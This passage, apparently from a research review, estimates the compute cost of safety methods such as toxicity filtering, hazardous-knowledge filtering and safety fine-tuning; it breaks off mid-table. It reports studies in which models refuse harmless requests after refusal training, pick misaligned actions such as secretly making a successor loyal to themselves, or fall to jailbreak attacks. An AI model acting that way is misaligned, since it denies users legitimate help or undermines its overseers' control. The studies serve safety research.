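The lower bound assumes that pretraining has diminishing returns, so the first half of the text adds at least half of the total improvement. Ordinary pretraining improved the score by 18.7 points, from 53.4 to 72.1. Lowering the score by 0.7 points would then require removing at least 0.7/18.7, or 3.7%, of the compute, so the compute multiple is at least 1.04. The same calculation gives at least 1.06 for filtering, 1.5 for advantage-weighted regression and 3.9 for reward-weighted regression.

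The upper bound assumes that each doubling of the training text adds no more points than the one before. The paper doesn't state how much text OpenAI used for GPT-2 small. If it was ten times as much, a tenfold increase in compute added 3.9 points, and conditional training has a cost multiple of at most:

10^(0.7/3.9) ≈ 1.5

If OpenAI used 30 times as much text, the limit is about 1.8. Better text may also explain part of GPT-2's lead. If it explains half of the 3.9 points, the limit for a tenfold increase is 2.3. In the privacy task, the same method gives conditional training a gain multiple of about 1.3 or less. The GLUE results support a multiple of about 1 for conditional training at this scale, but they rule out a large increase in required compute only if these assumptions hold. The evidence lacks ordinary pretraining runs at two or three smaller sizes, followed by the same GLUE tests.

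Scoring the training text added more compute for the toxicity models. Detoxify is itself based on a 124-million-parameter model, and it had to process all the training text. Processing text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the scoring added about a third to pretraining compute. That share falls as the trained model grows, and the same scorer would add less than 0.1% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

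### Feedback throughout or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback works better from the start. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used feedback for the rest. In the privacy task, the scores for leaked personal details were as follows (lower is better):

| Tokens with feedback | Privacy score |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
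| Last 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 330 million | 0.0023 |

All three models processed the same number of tokens, so they used the same training compute, apart from scoring. The model with feedback throughout is safer for roughly the same compute.

A different ratio comes from estimating how much late feedback it would take to reach a score of 0.0013. A fivefold increase in late feedback, from 330 million to 1.66 billion tokens, lowered the score by about 22%. If every further fivefold increase did the same, matching the model with feedback throughout would take about 14 billion tokens of feedback after the initial 1.66 billion, or nearly five times the total training compute. This estimate extends a line through two points, and the score might level off before reaching 0.0013. It also describes the compute needed for a given level of privacy, so it can't offset a loss of capability.

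Even the smaller of these late stages was 10% of all training, while the fine-tuning projects Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.1% and 1.6%. They compared early feedback with supervised fine-tuning. They also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse, so the experiment doesn't show that early feedback beats a well-tuned RLHF process.

### Removing toxic text

Filtering is the simplest way to keep a model from imitating toxic text, and many developers use it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured its effect on the performance of models with 1.5 billion parameters. From C4, a large collection of web pages, they removed documents that an automatic classifier rated as likely to be toxic. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on subjects from biomedicine to common sense.

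| Share of C4 kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|
| 98% | +0.2 |
| 95% | −0.7 |
| 86% | −1.2 |
| 76% | −2.0 |
| 61% | −2.7 |

The heavily filtered models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, which matters for content moderation. Longpre and colleagues note that the lower question-answering scores might result from less training data, but their other results suggest that data loss doesn't fully explain the drop. A filter that removed low-quality text and kept 73% of C4 raised the score by 1.2, whereas the toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0.

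One likely reason is that toxic documents are often well written. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source the researchers examined, and some of the highest quality ratings. When they removed the least toxic 8% of documents instead, the question-answering score rose by 1.7.

These changes can't be converted into training compute because they were measured at only one model size. Converting them would require a run of the unfiltered recipe at a second size, with the same fine-tuning and questions.

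Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether removing toxic text makes later alignment harder. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan posts. This suggests the model had learned a more distinct representation of toxicity, which should be easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities.

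They suppressed it with activation steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model writes. They tested the models on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and measured the alignment tax as loss on ordinary web text. They didn't train a series of model sizes either, so these losses can't be properly converted to compute. The last column below is only an illustration, which assumes a β of 0.05, as in the earlier worked examples, and uses the clean model without steering as the baseline.

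| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 1 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 1.3 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 2.5 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.7 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 | 1.2 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
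| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 | 6.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 | 77 |

On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model produced less toxic text than strong steering of the clean one, with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 7.7. The advantage was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. Reaching a toxicity of about 20 carried a penalty of 1.5 for the 4chan model and 2.5 for the clean one, and reaching 13 or 14 carried a penalty of 6.3 for the 4chan model and 7.7 for the clean one. The 4chan model also used about 11% more training compute, because the 4chan posts were added to the clean text without replacing any of it.

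The benefit extended to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model had a ToxiGen score of 38.9 and a loss of 2.71, while the model with 10% 4chan data had a score of 27.5 and a loss of 2.73. Steering became less effective with more than 10% 4chan data. Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to differ for other models.

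### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept the information in harmful web pages but changed how it was presented. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite mid-range pages to add context. For example, a page of lynching postcards was turned into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into essays explaining why such requests are wrong.

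The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then gave them all similar safety training. After that, nearly every attack failed, whichever text the model was pretrained on. Differences appeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, which weakened the effect of the safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K (mathematics) |
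|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% |
| Harmless text only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With refusals and moral essays too | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% |

Training only on harmless text made the models easier to attack, which fits the finding about 4chan. Training on the full mix halved the success rate of attacks without lowering the average benchmark score.

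Maini and colleagues also used a method similar to conditional training, scattering a warning token through harmful passages during pretraining. When the model writes, a search procedure discards continuations that are likely to lead to that token. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the token only during fine-tuning. Starting during pretraining helped here too, in a model 14 times the size of those that Korbak and colleagues trained.

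The paper's summary reports the 8% figure alongside no performance loss, but its benchmark table covers only the changes to the data, not the warning token. The benchmarks are also weak evidence because all the models scored close to what guessing would achieve. They scored between 19% and 21% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and between 27% and 29% on MMLU, which has four. Models scoring this low have little measurable ability to lose, so these tests could miss a loss that would appear at a larger scale.

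The 0.1-point change in the average cannot be converted into training compute without results from the raw-text recipe at one or more other sizes, tested on the same nine benchmarks.

Preparing the data probably took far more compute than making up for any lost performance would. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model to rate the pretraining data and an 8-billion-parameter model to generate about 100 billion tokens of new text. If the first model processed all 600 billion tokens that the researchers filtered, the two steps took about 10²² FLOP. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so preparing the data would have taken about 1.6 times as much compute as the training itself. However, other developers can reuse the data, and for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, preparing it would take only about 4%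 as much compute as training.

### Text about well-behaved AI

The training text also describes AI systems, often unflatteringly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One version had most of this text removed. Two others had an extra 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, with the systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

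They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current one. The first column below is for scenarios the synthetic documents covered, and the second is for scenarios they did not cover.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
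|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on new scenarios suggests that the model didn't simply memorise the right answers. But the effect may depend on documents that closely resemble the test, because stories about kind and reliable AI companions helped much less. The scenarios are also multiple-choice questions, so they measure which answer a model picks, not what it would do with real tools.

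The advantage persisted through later training. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining also did better than the unchanged model, at 21%, which again resembles the 4chan result. However, models trained on the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time, so exposure to bad examples doesn't reliably help.

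Adding examples of good behavior after pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. When tested without a system prompt after post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13% of the time. The rate was 15% when the examples were added in an extra stage of one billion tokens after pretraining, which took about 0.2% more training compute. Korbak and colleagues had found a much bigger advantage to starting early, but they were trying to suppress behaviors that ordinary text kept reinforcing, which may be harder than teaching a model how an AI assistant behaves.

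Tice and colleagues report a capability loss of two to four percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks, and call it a minimal safety tax.

| Model after post-training | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Good examples throughout | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Good examples in the extra stage | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Bad examples throughout | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

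The model with bad examples lost almost as much as the one with good examples. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from adding synthetic text or changing the order of the training data, not from whether the examples are good or bad. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute, since the researchers lacked the resources to train each version more than once.

The loss of two to four points can't be converted into training compute because every model in the study is the same size. Making up for it could still take considerable extra compute. If ten times the compute added 10 points to the average, recovering four points would take 2.5 times the compute.

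The missing run would be fairly cheap, at about $9,000. It would use the unchanged recipe with half the parameters and half the text, and therefore a quarter of the compute of a full training run, which Tice and colleagues price at about $35,000. The compute multiple for good examples throughout pretraining would be below 4 if this smaller model scored below 0.45, and above 4 if it scored higher.

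## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

Toxicity is mostly a matter of style, since a model can encode what an insult is without producing one. But some knowledge is hazardous in itself, such as what makes a virus more contagious. A developer can remove text about these subjects before pretraining so that the model never learns them.

Filtering affects capability in two domains, and each needs its own compute multiple. The forget domain is the knowledge the developer wants the model to lack, and the retain domain is everything it should still learn. A filter that multiplies the compute needed to reach a given capability in the forget domain by 1,000 is working very well, and it imposes an alignment tax only if it reduces capability in the retain domain.

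### Filtering documents or single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models were too small to show real dangerous abilities. They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

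They compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical. A token filter keeps the page and blocks only the medical words and phrases in it. Medical text is scattered widely. A page about growing vegetables without soil may mention salmonella in passing, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves a lot of medical text in the pages it keeps.

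Rathi and Radford tried two versions of the token filter:

- With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but gets no training in predicting them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated a medical feature more weakly, to catch whole phrases. They then trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of these labels and ran it on the full pretraining text.

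That classifier is built on two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. If each has 224 million parameters, running them takes about 8% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and training them takes about another 12%. This direct overhead of about 20% is considerable for a small model, but it would be only about 0.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model with the same ratio of text to parameters.

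### The slowdown on medicine

Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical research articles and used loss matching to find how much compute the unfiltered recipe would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering slowed it by a factor of about 30. Their appendix defines the slowdown as the baseline's compute divided by the filtered model's, which for token removal would be less than 1/7,000. The figures they quote are the inverse of that ratio, so they already show how many times as much compute the filtered model needs to match the baseline's loss.

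Compute in this series grows with the square of model size, so the compute multiples also correspond to smaller unfiltered models. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model is about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters when trained with token removal, or 330 million when trained with document filtering.

The figure of 7,000 may be an extrapolation. Training compute rises by a factor of about 890 from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so the matching baseline would have used about an eighth of the compute of the 61-million-parameter model. The paper also lists settings for a 13-million-parameter model, and if the baseline series included it, 7,000 would be within the range of the data. The multiple of 30 is well within the range either way.

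Both filters became more effective as the models grew, because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute for the filtered models than for the baseline. Training on the filtered data would therefore take even more than 7,000 times the compute to reach the baseline's loss. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

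The loss results could be misleading because loss masking directly changes how the model learns to predict medical words, so exams are a fairer test. After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. In free-form answers, they used medical terms but almost always incorrectly. For example, one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

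The quality and timing of the filter both affected the slowdown. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the filter off for the first 40% of training made it about ten times less effective. Korbak and colleagues also found that feedback worked better when it was used from the start of pretraining.

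### What token filtering did to other subjects

Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss on exam questions from other sciences and the humanities. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Answers to everyday requests also became very slightly worse, though this result comes from a single training run.

The paper plots the losses on biology and on general text but doesn't give their values, so it shows the direction of the retain-domain multiple but not its size. A small increase in loss could easily be invisible on such a chart.

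A stricter filter is likely to do some harm to the model's general performance. In a test on 521-million-parameter models, the researchers removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, and the most aggressive settings made the models worse at predicting all kinds of text. But when token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

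Filtering could also have made the models harder to align, as removing toxic text did in some experiments with 4chan posts. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

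They suggest that a model can easily detect unfamiliar material in a medical question, but that toxic text is harder to detect because it uses familiar words in a different way. This would explain why filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for style or attitude.

### Confining biology to a few parameters

At the scale of pretraining, a filter will always miss some hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method designed to tolerate such mistakes. It keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which the developer later deletes.

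In the main experiment, the forget domain was biology and the training text was English Wikipedia. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which gather information from earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process it. Training then depended on the label of each article:

1. For biology articles, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training updates only the reserved ones.
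2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. For all remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Mislabelled biology would end up in the third group. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, they should also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text. The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, a 64-million-parameter model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model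 would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The share that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers compared SGTM with two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment (the "neighbouring sciences" in the table), since those articles often contain some biology. The table gives the compute penalties, with the equivalent multiples in brackets.

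| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5% (cost 1.05) | −10% (gain 1.10) | −15% (gain 1.15) |
| Neighbouring sciences | 38% (cost 1.6) | 7% (cost 1.08) | 67% (cost 3.0) |
| Biology | 99% (cost 100) | 95% (cost 20) | 96% (cost 25) |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others, which hardly changes the multiple. The biology figure is much less precise, and with rounding the multiple could be from 67 to 200. That is beyond the 56-fold range of compute in the baseline series. The multiples for the two filters are within that range.

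### Why filtering appeared to improve general knowledge

The negative penalties mean that the baseline would have needed 10% or 15% more compute to match the filtered models on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so when a filter removed biology articles, the model trained on more text about culture, geography and history, the subjects covered by the general-knowledge test.

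This extra text explains only part of the weak filter's gain. Removing 3.7% of the tokens leaves room for about 3.8% more of everything else, well short of 10%. The model may also have stored general knowledge in parameters that would otherwise have stored biology. Error in the scaling curve could explain some of the rest.

Because SGTM has a 5% compute penalty and the weak filter has a 10% gain, SGTM needs about 1.16 times as much compute as the weak filter. It needs about 1.21 times as much as the strict filter.

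Whether the 67% penalty on neighbouring sciences is an alignment tax depends on the developer's aims. The strict filter removed those subjects deliberately, but only to get rid of the biology in them. Most developers would want their model to learn chemistry and medicine. The 7% penalty from the weak filter is harder to avoid. That filter left these subjects in place, but training on some biology helps a model predict text about medicine.

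SGTM has a larger compute penalty than the weak filter in both retain domains. In return, its loss on biology is higher than either filter's at any given level of general knowledge. The extra compute would be easiest to justify if a developer expected to miss much of the hazardous text. With nearly perfect labels, a simple filter would require less compute and work about as well.

SGTM had a much better trade-off than gradient routing, the earlier method it builds on. At the end of training, the gradient-routing model had about the same losses as the weak-filter model had a fifth of the way through. This suggests that gradient routing needs around five times as much compute as the weak filter to reach the same losses, although a model partway through training is a poor substitute for a completed shorter run.

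Unlike a filter, SGTM can produce two models from one training run. Before deleting the reserved parameters, a developer could keep a full version for trusted users such as biosecurity researchers. With the main settings, the full version was still poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, or a multiple of 6.7. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30%, or about 1.4, with almost no change in other subjects. With those settings, the biology penalty after deletion was 88%, or about 8.3, so the public version was better at biology than it would have been with either filter.

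Shilov and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they used military topics as the forget domain instead. But they calculated all their penalties from loss on Wikipedia text, and biology is probably a larger share of Wikipedia than weapons knowledge is of ordinary training data. The penalties for removing a rarer subject could be quite different.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a mix of web pages, academic text and solved tasks. The filtering targeted knowledge related to biological threats, which they measured with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons but not dangerous in themselves.

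The filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document with at least two of them. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of those in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. The other version passed flagged documents to a classifier, which could clear them for use in training.

The word list was deliberately broad. In one test it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than in ordinary web text, so the list was probably much less precise in real use, and most of the text it removed was harmless.

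The researchers trained models with every combination of the two filters. The biothreat column shows accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Main-stage filter | Final-stage filter | Biothreat | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
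| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

On a harder version of the test, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the strictest filter lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of random guessing. All the models are the same size, so neither drop can be converted into a slowdown like the ones Rathi and Radford measured.

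O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated capabilities, and three of the four filtered models have a higher average score than the baseline. However, most of the largest gain comes from LAMBADA, where the baseline's score is uncertain because the paper reports 47.1 in one appendix and 51.9 in another for what appears to be the same model. Using the second appendix's scores raises the baseline's average from 56.0 to 57.3, which removes most of the apparent gains.

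That gap of 1.3 points roughly indicates the smallest increase in compute these tests could detect. If ten times the compute added 10 points to the average, 1.3 points would correspond to about 1.35 times the compute. If it added only 5 points, they would correspond to about 1.8 times. The results therefore make it unlikely that filtering doubles the required compute, but the tests could easily miss an increase of 10% or 20%, and they would not detect a penalty as small as SGTM's 5% on general knowledge.

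The table does suggest a small loss. Both models with the word list in the final stage scored about 43.2 on MMLU, 1.7 points below the baseline. Only four of MMLU's 57 topics are biology or close to it. If the topics count equally, those four would have to fall by an average of 24 points to explain the whole drop, which would probably bring the model's scores on them almost to chance. Some of the loss is therefore likely in other subjects, such as clinical medicine. The final stage included a lot of academic text, where a list of technical terms would remove more useful material than it does from web text. Adding the classifier at that stage recovered some or nearly all of the lost points.

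Calculating a proper retain-domain multiple would require an unfiltered model trained with less compute. O'Brien and colleagues published intermediate versions of most of their models, so researchers could use these to estimate a baseline curve without training new models. The curve would be only approximate, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so an unfinished model does worse than one from a completed run of the same length.

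Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the training run's compute. The training total includes extra operations that the researchers' software used to save memory. With the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter and token, the filter's share would be about 1.2%. About 70% of the filtering compute went into building the filter, mainly into having a large model write example documents, and another developer could reuse that work.

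### Anthropic's experiment and later work

Anthropic reported a similar experiment the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

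The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, prose or code at the filter setting they chose. Mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some settings and gains at others. A stricter filter mainly risked harming knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

The most accurate classifier on the researchers' test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, given written instructions. It was too expensive to run on every document, so they tried it as a second check on those that a small classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data answered weapons questions slightly more accurately than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the synthetic test documents differed too much from real web pages.

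Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized and don't give their training compute, so neither the forget-domain nor the retain-domain change can be converted into a compute multiple. Small increases in required compute would also be hard to see on their scale for prose and code. The scale is based on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises exponentially with loss, and a score of 1 means no change. For a model with a loss of 2 and a β of 0.05, a score of 0.99 would mean needing about 1.1 times the training compute to reach the same loss.

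*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, late 2026) filters medical text out of pretraining and alternates ordinary training on the remaining text with steps that deliberately worsen the model's predictions of medical text. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, greater resistance to learning medicine later came with a higher loss on the text the model was meant to retain, though this trade-off became more favourable as models grew. The paper's main reported figure, a factor of more than 20, is a ratio of tokens in later training, so it isn't comparable with the 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining.

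Filtering is also common in models that learn from biological sequences. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers protein models of several sizes, each with different amounts of filtering, and measures how much compute it takes to regain the missing ability. This measures how durable the protection is. Measuring the retain-domain tax, the loss of performance on harmless proteins, would require a separate test.

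### When a developer is short of text

O'Brien, Chen, Shilov and their colleagues all gave their filtered models as much training text as the baseline. Chen and colleagues did this by drawing on a larger pool of documents. A developer that already uses all the suitable text it can find couldn't replace what a filter removes, so filtering could have a drawback that these experiments don't measure.

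A simple calculation gives a rough limit on this cost. In compute-optimal training, parameters and text grow together, so compute grows with the square of the amount of text:

compute ∝ parameters × tokens ∝ tokens²

Suppose that a filter removes 8.42% of the text, the share of documents that the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed from the main stage of pretraining. The largest compute-optimal training run that the remaining text can support is then:

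(1 − 0.0842)² ≈ 0.84

The developer's best run would use about 16% less compute, a factor of about 1.19. The real penalty should be smaller, because the developer can make up the missing tokens by repeating about 9% of the remaining text instead of training a smaller model. The penalty then depends on how much the model learns from a repeated token compared with a new one.

| Value of a repeated token | Effective loss of text | Cost multiple |
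|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4% | 1.19 |
| Half a new token | 4.2% | 1.09 |
| 90% of a new token | 0.8% | 1.02 |

The evidence suggests that a little repetition does hardly any harm. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text to train their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, and average scores barely fell, though their benchmarks were too noisy to rule out a compute multiple of 1.19. The Wikipedia experiment is more sensitive. Shilov and colleagues had 3.7 billion tokens of text and trained on about 5.1 billion, so the baseline model went through Wikipedia about 1.37 times. Removing biology raised this to about 1.43. The calculation above would predict a compute multiple of up to 1.08 from the lost text, but the model improved on general knowledge.

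That result also depends on which text the filter removed. The calculation treats every token as equally useful, but articles about cell biology probably do little for a model's knowledge of geography. The assumption is more reasonable for neighbouring sciences, where the weak filter's cost multiple was 1.08. Neither experiment shows how filtering would affect a developer that already repeats its text many times. Another repetition would probably help such a developer much less.

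The limit of 1.19 could be too low, because *Deep Ignorance* reports the share of documents removed, not the share of tokens. Longer documents are more likely to contain two terms from a list, so the removed documents may be longer than average. If they were on average twice as long as the rest, the filter would have removed about 15.5% of the tokens, and the limit would be 1.40.

A more selective filter would help a developer in this position most. O'Brien and colleagues also built a filter that removed a document only if its classifier was at least 50% confident that the text was hazardous. This filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage instead of 8.42%, which lowers the limit to about 1.02 if those documents are of ordinary length, but it may let more of the hazardous text through.

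## Safety fine-tuning of reasoning models

Filtering changes pretraining, so pretraining compute is a natural unit for measuring its downside. Reasoning models gain much of their ability after pretraining, often through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded a base model only for correct answers in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no change in pretraining compute. The model's answers grew longer during training, and both length and score jumped when the company doubled the maximum answer length to about 66,000 tokens.

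A scaling curve based on pretraining compute therefore holds only for one recipe of reasoning training and one limit on thinking. A developer could also make up a lost point with more reinforcement learning or longer answers, without more pretraining.

DeepSeek's last training stage rewarded the model for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to train it on mathematics and code. As with the newer constitutional recipes, comparing scores before and after would mix the effects of safety training and reasoning training. DeepSeek did isolate the effect of a reward for keeping the reasoning in a single language. This reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people found the reasoning easier to read.

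### Two kinds of refusal data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, kept the two kinds of training apart. They started with finished reasoning models and fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the data five times. They compared two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
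- In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before declining.

Their main model was s1.1-32B, a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

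| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and halved the rate of harmful answers.

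Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model also lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one of them, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer. The other, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, lost only one point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%.

Some of the loss from DirectRefusal may come from the model refusing harmless questions or stopping its reasoning early. A later test supports this. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model refused none of them before safety training and about half after DirectRefusal.

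### Converting the losses

Xie and colleagues also published scores for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 without safety training. If Alibaba pretrained both sizes of Qwen on the same amount of text, pretraining the larger one took about 4.6 times as much compute (32/7). The larger s1.1 scored 20.2 points higher on GPQA, 11.2 higher on MATH500 and 13.1 higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

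SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 7.1 points, so log-linear interpolation gives:

cost multiple = 4.6^(7.1/20.2) ≈ 1.7

After DirectRefusal fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored below the untreated 7-billion-parameter model, so we can give only a lower bound on the equivalent loss of training compute. Xie and colleagues repeated that experiment, and the table includes both runs.

| Safety training of s1.1-32B | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K |
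|---|---|---|---|
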